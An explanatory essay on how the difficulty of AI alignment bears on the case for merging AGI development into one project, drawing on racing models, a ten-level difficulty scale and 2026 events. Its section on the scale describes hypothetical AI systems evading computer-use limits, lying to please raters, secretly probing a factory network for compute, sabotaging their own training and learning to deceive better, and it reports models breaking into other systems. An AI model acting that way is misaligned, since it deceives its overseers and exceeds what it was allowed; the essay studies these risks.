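# How Alignment Difficulty Changes the Case for Consolidating AGI Development

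## What consolidation and alignment difficulty mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies, mainly in the United States and China, are competing to build it. Consolidation would replace those competitors with a single project for a country, a coalition or the whole world, and most proposals would have a government lead or supervise it. People who favour consolidation on safety grounds mostly argue that a developer with no close rival would have time to stop and check its work. Opponents mostly object that whoever controlled the only project would have power nobody else could match.

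Whether one AGI project would be safer than several depends largely on how hard alignment is. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or overseers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. If ordinary care is enough, competing companies will probably manage it too, so extra time helps little, and consolidation mainly puts very capable, obedient AI under fewer people. If alignment takes years of research that nobody in a race would finish, a hurried developer may lose control of its AI, and then it hardly matters how many people oversaw the developer. If nobody can align such a system at all, a single project that builds one anyway will reach the same outcome as a race, but later.

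### Forms of consolidation

A merger between companies is the mildest form of consolidation. Any developer that stays out remains a rival, so even a merger of all the American developers would leave Chinese competitors. The new firm would answer to its shareholders unless the government attached conditions to the deal.

A national project goes further. A government gathers its country's researchers, chips and models into one programme, either by taking over the companies or by contracting with them on terms they can't easily refuse. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The word "racing" makes speed the programme's purpose.

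That purpose could conflict with safety. A developer's lead is how many months it is ahead of its nearest rival, and its usable lead is the part it can use for safety work without being overtaken. A national project removes domestic rivals, so the relevant lead becomes the one over other countries. But a programme whose whole justification is beating China may find it politically hard to stop, even when stopping would be wise. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralizing AGI development, raises this worry.

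A coalition project pools the work of several allied countries. Pooling adds chips and researchers, which could lengthen the coalition's lead over everyone outside it. It could also prompt China to centralize its own effort, in which case the lead might not grow.

A worldwide project would include China, leaving no rivals to overtake it except secret ones. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund jointly. In October 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees about three paths the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He named one after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a CERN for AI. Under that plan, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the main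 developers would merge or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries. If China didn't join, this would be a coalition rather than a worldwide project, and two blocs would still be racing.

Another of Altman's endgames is consolidation without anyone's agreement. One developer's AI becomes able to improve itself, and the developer grows rich enough to keep chips from its competitors and then "melt everyone else's GPUs" (GPUs are the chips that AI runs on). Such a developer would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. How large a lead this requires depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If that takes weeks, a three-month lead could be enough. Altman called this endgame "terrible" and reportedly prefers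 an international inspectorate, which isn't consolidation because it would leave the competing developers in place.

A single project could still have many sellers if, as Forethought describes, companies adapted the project's models and competed to sell access to them. That would spread the benefits more widely, but it would depend on the government keeping its policy, which is less reliable than the pressure companies face from competitors.

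### A ten-level scale of alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty means how much work, and what kind of technique, it takes to align AI powerful enough to transform the world. Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and informed people disagree enormously. In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people there treated difficulty as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, rather than betting on one answer, and saw research as a way to cover more and more of it. He marked points on the spectrum with loose comparisons, such as building a working steam engine and solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

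Later that year, Sammy Martin divided the spectrum into ten levels, each defined by the technique that would be enough to align AI. A follow-up a year later, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, repeats the scale and gives examples of what failure might look like at different levels.

| Level | What would be enough to align transformative AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, provided developers don't train the system toward plainly bad goals |
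| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback from AI systems fills the gaps in the human ratings |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability, meaning tools for reading what goes on inside a model |
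| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

At levels 1 to 3, current training methods suffice as long as developers apply them carefully. Failures still happen, but they are visible. In the follow-up's example, an automated research system tried to get around limits on its computer use and download software without permission. Its objective rewarded finishing the research and didn't include staying within limits. The system didn't try to hide what it was doing, and its developers caught it. Problems like this require something close to ordinary debugging with higher stakes. Developers find the mistake, patch it, report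 it, and hope that progress isn't too fast for the patches to keep up.

Levels 4 to 7 need scalable oversight, interpretability and other methods that are still experimental, because from level 4 upward good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. Suppose an AI adviser tells the truth whenever someone can check its answer. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, a question no human expert can answer. The adviser gives a false answer because it would please the people who rate it, while the true answer would irritate them. The budget figures will eventually expose the lie, but the adviser will already have been rewarded for it. This is a level 4 or 5 failure, and better oversight could catch it.

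Level 6 is worse, and *How difficult is AI Alignment?* illustrates it with a hypothetical factory scheduling system that has acquired the goal of getting more computing power. The system produces excellent schedules while secretly studying the factory's network for a weakness, and it passes up small opportunities because it is waiting for a particular one. No test of its behaviour would expose it, so its developers would have to examine its internal workings. A level 7 system also resists training. For instance, it might deliberately make unrelated mistakes so that training corrects those and leaves its real goal unchanged. Even at these levels, developers can still run experiments and correct their own mistakes.

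At levels 8 to 10 that stops working, and alignment needs new foundations or is impossible. The system's abilities jump, and methods that worked on weaker systems fail. A company might spend years removing deception from every model up to human level, apply the same methods to a stronger one, and discover after releasing it that it had only become better at deceiving. There may be only one attempt. If alignment is this difficult, the natural policy is a moratorium, an enforced halt to AI development above some level of capability, rather than a better-organised attempt to build AGI.

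The scale is ordinal and informal. Level 8 is harder than level 4, but not twice as hard, and the steps between levels aren't equal. Martin's impression is that the big jumps come between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The ordering is also his judgement. Interpretability could turn out to be easier than scalable oversight, which would change the order of the middle levels.

The difficulty of alignment also depends on which system one is trying to align. An AI just good enough to take over alignment research may be much easier to align than one of unlimited ability. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his colleagues have argued that aligning the less capable system is enough, because it could then help with the rest of the problem. Two people can therefore agree about every technique in the table and still choose different difficulty levels if they disagree widely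 about how capable the first aligned system must be.

The levels also measure only technical difficulty, so a careless company can fail at level 2. "Alignment is easy" means that the remedy is known, but a race can still be harmful because developers may not bother to use it.

### The two dangers

AI takeover means misaligned AI systems gaining control that humans cannot take back. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, if a developer trains a system whose aims differ from the intended ones, fails to notice, and gives it access to computers, money and people who trust it. By the time the system acts on its own aims, nobody can switch it off. The harder alignment is, the more likely this becomes. Competition encourages haste, which further raises the risk wherever more care would have helped. The number of projects also matters, because five developers who each build a system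 capable of takeover have five chances to get alignment wrong.

A power grab means a person or small group using obedient AI to seize illegitimate and lasting control. The AI is aligned in the sense that it pursues what its overseers intend, but alignment in this sense doesn't require their intentions to be good. Would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and obedient AI could replace many of those people. If there were one project instead of several, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to detect such a plot.

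Forethought weighed these dangers for a single Western project and tentatively concluded that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. It expects only a small reduction in takeover risk, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could instead calm the race between Western companies. Forethought stresses its uncertainty and says the relative size of the two risks is unclear. Two people who place alignment difficulty at level 2 and level 6 could agree with most of its reasoning about China and regulation and still disagree about the conclusion, because a small reduction in a very large risk may be worth a lot.

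### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The United States has no single AGI project. Private companies still do the work, in competition, and the government supervises them lightly.

The idea of a government project has some surprising sympathisers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman. Around the beginning of March 2026, he took questions on X about OpenAI's agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. SoylentNews quotes him as writing that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that nationalization didn't seem very likely on the current course. People were asking because, as Financial Express' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate* recounts, Anthropic had just refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company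 a supply chain risk. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make businesses accept government contracts. *Fortune* speculated that this would have been a soft kind of nationalization. The threat suggests how a government could get much of the control a national project would give it without buying or merging companies.

In June President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Stakes alone wouldn't be consolidation, because the three companies would still be rivals.

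The administration's actions in the autumn left the companies separate. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", and in November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a press release at the time that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (quoted in Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something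 called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

Calls for something stronger have grown louder. On 30 October, Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in his essay *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. By early December, no government step in that direction was publicly known, and Anthropic had moved the other way by listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raising $81.3 billion from investors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for shared limits on AI development, but their proposals would bind competing companies without combining them. When the administration's task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates for audits and board reviews, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* still listed six companies,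 with SpaceX in place of xAI.

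## How removing competitors could buy time

A developer with a close rival has a reason to skip any safety work that takes time. Replacing the competitors with one project should weaken that reason. The project could use its larger lead to slow down once its AI became dangerous, giving its researchers time to test the system and fix any problems they found. This argument is most of the safety case for consolidation, and it fails if any of its steps fails. A foreign rival may catch up, the project's leaders may decline to slow down, or the researchers may have no good use for the time.

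### An example with gaps of 3 and 7 months

Suppose a country has several AGI developers. The leader's nearest domestic rival is 3 months behind it, and its nearest foreign rival is 7 months behind. If the leader stops for longer than 3 months, the domestic rival overtakes it, so its usable lead is 3 months at most. If the government then merges all the domestic developers into one project, the nearest remaining rival is the foreign one, and the usable lead rises to at most 7 months, a gain of up to 4 months.

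A merger extends the lead only if it includes the leader's closest competitor. If the company 3 months behind the leader stays out, the usable lead is still 3 months, however many others join.

The example assumes that consolidation doesn't change anyone's speed. Pooling chips could make the project faster and lengthen its lead, but other effects would shorten the lead, and a total reduction of 4 months would erase the gain. If reorganising delays the project by 2 months and the foreign rival responds by arriving 2 months sooner, the project's lead falls to 3 months, the same as the leading company had before.

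These numbers are invented because the real ones are hard to measure from outside. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, looked at how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the frontier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute looked at Chinese open-weight models, but only on cyber tasks. Neither compared two developers' best private systems, and the gap between those is what limits a pause. A company may release its models late or keep its strongest one for its own research. A country could also be close behind on cyber tasks but much further behind in automating AI research.

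### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing one.

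A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is the level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind if another team succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. This is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team wins, but it can't be as safe as it likes, because too much caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake it. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that becomes its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two are equal when

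s = Δ/e

so this is as much safety as the leader can afford (up to the maximum of 1). With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. A leader that is 0.7 ahead does so 30% of the time. If complete safety costs ten months of delay, these two leads correspond to 3 and 7 months, and merging the domestic developers more than halves the risk.

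That result assumes equal enmity between all competitors, as Armstrong and colleagues do, but a foreign rival probably minds losing more than a domestic one. Suppose enmity is 0.5 between companies in the same country and 1 across the border. The domestic rival would then allow the leader a safety level of 0.6, and the foreign rival would allow 0.7. The leader is limited to 0.6 before the merger and 0.7 after it. The risk falls only from 40% to 30%, because the merger removes the domestic rival, which cared less about losing.

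More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ and enmity (e) both set to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If capabilities are public, the risks are 67% and 83%. More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues think this is a special case, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

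In the model, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or any rival's, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. A leader that learns it is far ahead becomes more careful, but the model produces enough close races to outweigh this.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so μ is small when alignment is the harder part. A very able team can then lose to a reckless one. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the risk is zero when μ is 2, 50% when μ is 1, and 75% when μ is 0.5.

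In this model, difficulty only slows a team down. Any team willing to accept the delay can achieve complete safety, and a team with no competitors would choose to. The model's assumptions therefore guarantee that consolidating development into a single worldwide project removes all the risk. This is a reasonable simplification for the lower and middle levels of the ten-level difficulty scale, but near the top, even a patient developer might not know how to make AGI safe.

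*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of competing labs affects the pace of AI development. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. The scenario runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With two labs, this period lasts 27.7 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, it lasts 18 months and the chance is 75%, and with four or five, it lasts 14.6 months and the chance is 81%.

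In Gan's formula, each of three racing labs accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative risk by at least 33 times as much as a single decision-maker for the whole industry would require. Most of this difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest arises because each lab ignores part of the danger its speed creates for the others. Both effects disappear if there is only one lab.

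The numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. The fast race is therefore an assumption, and the strength of the contest is a possible explanation for it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the factor of 33 falls to about 7.

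The model also leaves out foreign rivals, so it overstates the benefit of consolidation. A lone lab with no deadline would take 69 months and have a 6% risk. The example's delay of about 4 months only lowers the risk from 75% to 66%.

### When everyone would share the disaster

Developers might be expected to slow down without any merger if the danger were great enough, since a disaster would hit them too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deploying costs I, and the winner takes a prize worth V if the AI is aligned, which has probability π. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. In a winner-takes-all race the expected payoffs are:

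- Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV > I, however large D is. Tan calls the cases where this holds but πV − (1 − π)D − I < 0 the "suicide region". In these cases, the player who deploys expects a net loss.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 200. Deploying first is then worth −60 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −100, so both players race, even though each would get 0 if nobody deployed. If D is 2,000 instead, the payoffs are −960 and −1,000, so the advantage of going first is still 40.

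The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of disaster. A project with no rival compares −60 for deploying with 0 for waiting, so it waits. Tan similarly argues that a leader can again weigh the catastrophe if it can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. In the 3-month and 7-month example, consolidation extends the time before a rival can deploy from 3 months to at most 7. After that, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether or not the leader deploys, so it again stops affecting the decision.

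Even a project that has time to weigh the catastrophe may not wait long enough, because removing its rivals doesn't make it count what other people stand to lose. If D is 60, deploying is worth 10 to the project, so it goes ahead. But the other player would also lose 60 in a disaster, and when Tan counts both losses, the total is −20.

Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. Suppose a player believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has 40%. If D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 200, then building AGI first is worth an extra 20 to that player. This bonus grows the more the player fears a catastrophe. The leaders of a national project might well believe they were more careful than a foreign government, and a merger wouldn't change that.

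A longer lead could also make the follower more dangerous. Tan expects that a country would consider rushing out an unsafe system of its own if it saw that its rival was about to deploy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simplified race pushed people towards unsafe development. This result is consistent with the concern, but it is weak evidence about governments because it comes from people playing a game.

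Other models allow for more restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. When neither is ahead, both pause if their AI is only somewhat beyond what existing safety methods can handle, and both race if it is far beyond. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both stable, so what each firm expects of the other can decide the outcome. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will quit.

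The other two models differ from Tan's mainly in whether a pause can influence the rival. Tan's players each make one final decision about deployment and can't persuade the other to wait, while the firms in the other two models make many decisions and can pause in response to a rival's pause. Information also looks more useful in these two models than in *Racing to the Precipice*, because it tells firms whether a rival has stopped rather than who is stronger. If these models are closer to the truth, competitors who can watch each other may be able to hold back without merging, and consolidation would help most where competitors can't watch each other.

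### Building up a lead to spend later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for getting far ahead and then using the lead. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that only "a healthy lead of democratic allies" would leave a margin of error around the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A country with a lead of many months can stop when a safety test goes badly, find out what went wrong and retrain the system, but a country only a few weeks ahead can't do much. Aschenbrenner also thinks American leadership is the only realistic route to an agreement that keeps superintelligence from spreading.

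The strategy is to hurry now in order to slow down later. Forethought accepts the basic logic, because a country with a bigger lead has less need to race at the end.

There is also an argument that early delay is worth less than late delay, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out in *Against racing to AGI* even though they oppose racing. Alignment research may depend on having advanced AI, because results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development also slows alignment research, and a year's delay gives researchers much less than a year's extra progress.

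This objection is strongest against slowing down today. Once a project has a system that can do useful research, researchers can keep working with it during a pause while they catch up. A pause still delays research on the next, more capable system, which nobody can study until somebody builds it. But the argument favours Aschenbrenner's order of events, provided the first half of his plan doesn't ruin the second.

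Consolidating American AGI development could shrink the country's lead by provoking its foreign rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, partly because it treats the other country's choice as fixed. A government that announces a crash programme makes its rival more likely to start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argued in October that China didn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If this is right, the 7-month gap exists partly because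 China isn't trying as hard as it could, and an openly competitive American project would be likely to make it try harder.

### How the extra months could disappear

Forethought thinks that if China centralised its own developers in response, it might do so more quickly and efficiently than the United States. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from.

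Theft could end the lead much faster. If spies copy the project's weights, a rival that was 7 months behind could catch up the next day. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the best government security. But it would also be a more valuable target, and might attract more serious attacks before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal but the motive to steal them would be stronger, and doesn't know which effect would be larger.

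Bureaucracy could slow a single project, and having fewer teams trying different approaches might reduce innovation. Much of an AI developer's speed comes from ordinary management, such as whom it hires, which experiments it runs first and how quickly it finds bugs in training. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace. A single project might not be as well run, and this would be less obvious without a domestic competitor for comparison. Slower progress at the dangerous stage would be good for safety if it came from extra testing, but delays from paperwork would use up the project's lead without making the AI safer.

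Even if a national project keeps its full 7-month lead, somebody still has to decide to use that time for safety work. A company that is 3 months ahead and uses 2 of them for safety work does more for safety than a national project that is 7 months ahead and uses none. A project founded to beat China could easily use none. Teams inside the project might also compete with each other. If promotions and chips go to whichever team has the most impressive model, researchers have much the same reason to cut corners as they had when they worked for separate companies.

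Consolidation also removes some competitive pressures that improve safety. Rivals examine each other's systems and readily publicise faults. A company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its competitors, or build a safer product because customers want one. Forethought thinks these effects would partly offset competition's pressure to cut corners.

How much competitors improve safety depends on alignment difficulty, because customers can reward only the safety they can see. At levels 1 to 3 of the difficulty scale, failures are visible, and a company whose AI keeps breaking its limits will lose business. From level 4 upward, a system can behave well whenever anyone is checking, so its customers have no reason to switch. Competitors' researchers might still find the problem, but only if they have enough access to look for it. Competition therefore improves safety most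 when alignment is easy, which is also when the extra months gained by removing competitors matter least.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until a new version without the pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This directly supports the first part of the case for consolidation, because a company with a reputation for caution had concluded that it couldn't promise to stop while others were close behind. Under a rule like this, a 7-month lead would be more likely than a 3-month lead to count as significant.

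Then, in the summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training while still competing. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The paused part was reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

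So companies can sometimes pause despite competition, contrary to a strict reading of Tan's model. But these pauses were short and partial. Two weeks is less than a sixth of a 3-month lead, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. Each company also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to having a comfortable lead, since another incident could have brought lawsuits or regulation. And a company gives up less by pausing when a main competitor is dealing with similar problems.

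OpenAI's next pause is a better test. In late September it again stopped training its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). A company that pauses until it has safeguards can't know in advance how much of its lead it will use up. Such a pause is close to what advocates of consolidation want from a single project, and OpenAI began one while it had close competitors.

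A pause by one company has a limited effect because its competitors can keep going. In Gan's scenario, when one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two only reduce the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement from all three slowing down together. A national merger would solve this problem among American developers, but Chinese developers could still continue.

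## What extra time is worth at each level of difficulty

Suppose consolidation extends the usable lead from 3 months to 7, as its supporters hope, and the project's leaders spend all of it on safety. The 4 extra months prevent a disaster only if the safety work takes more than 3 months but no more than 7. The leading company would have finished 2 months of work without consolidation, and even the national project would run out of time if the work took five years.

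### Alignment that takes 1, 6 or 60 months

Let D be the months of work that alignment needs, T the months available without consolidation, and Δ the months that consolidation adds. Researchers succeed if D is no longer than the time they have, so the extra months raise their chance of success by

P(T < D ≤ T + Δ)

With T = 3 and Δ = 4, this is the probability that alignment takes more than 3 months but no more than 7.

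Nobody knows D, so the calculation needs a probability distribution for it. A reasonable choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of D follows a bell curve. It rules out negative times, and it makes D as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. If the median is m months and the natural logarithm of D has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of finishing within t months is Φ(ln(t/m)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. There is then about a two-thirds chance that D is within a factor of 2.7 of the median, or about 2 to 16 months for a median of 6 months.

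| Median of D | Chance of success in 3 months | Chance of success in 7 months | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 97% | 11 points |
| 6 months | 24% | 56% | 32 points |
| 60 months | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1 point |

The leads and the three medians are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured how many months alignment takes. But whatever the exact figures, extra time is worth little when researchers would probably succeed without it or when the solution is far out of reach. With these leads, the gain peaks at 33 points when the median is 4.6 months, so the 6-month case is close to the best one for consolidation.

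In the easy case, extra time cuts the chance of failure from 14% to 3%, which is still a lot if failure means AI takeover. But when alignment needs only about a month of work, a government could also try to make every company do that work, which is a much smaller intervention than merging them.

In the hard case, adding 4 months to the original 3 raises the chance of success more than tenfold, but the project still fails 98% of the time. Reaching even odds takes about 60 months, and adding five years instead of 4 months would raise the chance of success to 52%. A lead over China is very unlikely to last that long, so the time would have to come from an enforced halt.

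The peak in the middle is sharpest for people who think they roughly know how hard alignment is. With a spread of 2 instead of 1, the gains for the three medians are 13, 17 and 7 points. Someone that uncertain about D should still expect the extra months to be most valuable in the middle, but only by a small margin.

The ten-level difficulty scale ranks techniques, so it doesn't translate directly into months. But *How difficult is AI Alignment?* claims that the costs of making progress and of checking whether a technique works both rise steeply with the level. One reason is that researchers can't yet produce the worst failures in real systems, so they have to develop remedies on toy models that may be unrepresentative. If costs do grow by multiples, medians of 1, 6 and 60 months could loosely stand for the easy, middle and hard parts of the scale. The steep costs give consolidation a second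 possible benefit, because a national project might be able to afford safety work that few companies could.

### When extra months don't help

The calculation assumes that the project spends all the extra time on safety. If half of the 4 extra months go to making the AI more capable, the chance of success in the 6-month case rises from 24% to 43% instead of 56%.

Extra time can do harm if a project spends it on the wrong safety work. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* points out that a method too weak for the problem may still make an AI look aligned and make it more useful. At level 6, a project that spent 4 months training on human ratings would end up with a system that behaved better but had the same hidden goal, and its leaders would be more confident that it was safe to release. Without the extra time, they might have known that they hadn't solved the problem.

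The calculation also assumes that researchers can do the work before the dangerous system exists. At level 7 some of the work consists of experiments on such a system, so a project has to build one before those months count. From level 8 upward, no safe experiment gives the answer. If there is a probability q that the work can't be done in advance at all, the gain shrinks to

(1 − q) × P(T < D ≤ T + Δ)

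If q is one half, the 32 points in the 6-month case become 16. Since q probably rises with difficulty, this adjustment moves the peak further towards the easier side of the scale.

### Three strategies compared across difficulty and timelines

In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke compared three strategies across the ten difficulty levels and across timelines, meaning the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker. In cooperative development, competing developers carry on under national and international rules, and governments encourage defensive uses of AI, such as better cybersecurity. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies nationalises its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to build aligned AI first. The third strategy is a global moratorium.

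They presented their preferences as a heat map. If AI that capable is more than 20 years away, they prefer cooperative development at every level of difficulty, because there is time for research and institutions to mature. If it is less than 5 years away, they favour a national project when alignment is easy or moderately difficult. At levels 5 and 6, they think the case for a national project extends to somewhat longer timelines. From level 8 upward, they favour a moratorium, at least if the AI is less than about ten years away.

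Their reasons for a national project change as alignment gets harder. When alignment is easy and progress is fast, they worry mostly that many people could get hold of obedient, dangerous AI and misuse it before society had built defences. A government project could keep that AI out of their hands. This argument doesn't depend on needing more time for alignment. At moderate difficulty, they argue that regulators would struggle to make several companies do demanding safety work that is hard to check, whereas a central project could do as much alignment research on its systems as it wanted. When alignment is nearly infeasible, they think any sufficiently capable system will seek power whoever builds it, so a national project would fail too.

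As alignment gets harder, AI takeover becomes more likely, but consolidation eventually does less to prevent it. Between the 6-month and 60-month cases, the risk of failure without consolidation rises from 76% to almost 100%, while the amount that consolidation removes falls from 32 percentage points to 1. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about alignment should therefore favour consolidation more up to some point, and after that should give up on it and look for a way to stop AGI development.

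Three people chose the heat map's colours by judgement rather than calculating them from data or a formal model. They drew the map for a reader who starts out indifferent between the strategies, though they themselves consider a national project the riskiest strategy in itself and a moratorium the hardest to bring about. The map is therefore better used to decide which way to adjust one's view of each strategy than to decide which strategy is best. Someone who thinks a national project would probably start a war could accept the whole map and still oppose the project.

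Their second strategy also combines consolidation with racing. The map omits a single project that merges the competitors in order to go slowly. It also omits a worldwide project that spends five years on alignment before building anything dangerous, which would be both consolidation and a moratorium. So their preference for a moratorium at level 8 counts against a national project that is trying to win, but much less against a project that is willing to wait.

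Timelines also matter in the formula, because researchers can do some of the work before the final stage begins. If alignment needs 60 months of work and they finish 54 of them early, the hard case becomes the 6-month case by the time the lead matters. This requires early results to carry over to later systems, which is least likely when alignment is hardest. On very short timelines (their example is 2027), Martin and his colleagues lean towards a moratorium even when alignment is fairly easy, because nobody would have had time to prepare for misuse.

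### Whether AI researchers make each month worth more

The calculations so far use a fixed amount of research per month, but a month could contain far more if AI systems do much of the work. Suppose they speed up alignment research tenfold. A problem with a median of 60 months then has a median of 6 months, so 4 extra months raise the chance of success from 24% to 56% instead of from 0.1% to 1.6%. But a problem that had a median of 6 months now has a median of 0.6 months, and the same 4 months raise its chance only from 95% to 99%. Faster research therefore makes extra months more valuable for hard problems and less valuable for easier ones. The most that 4 months can add is still 33 percentage points.

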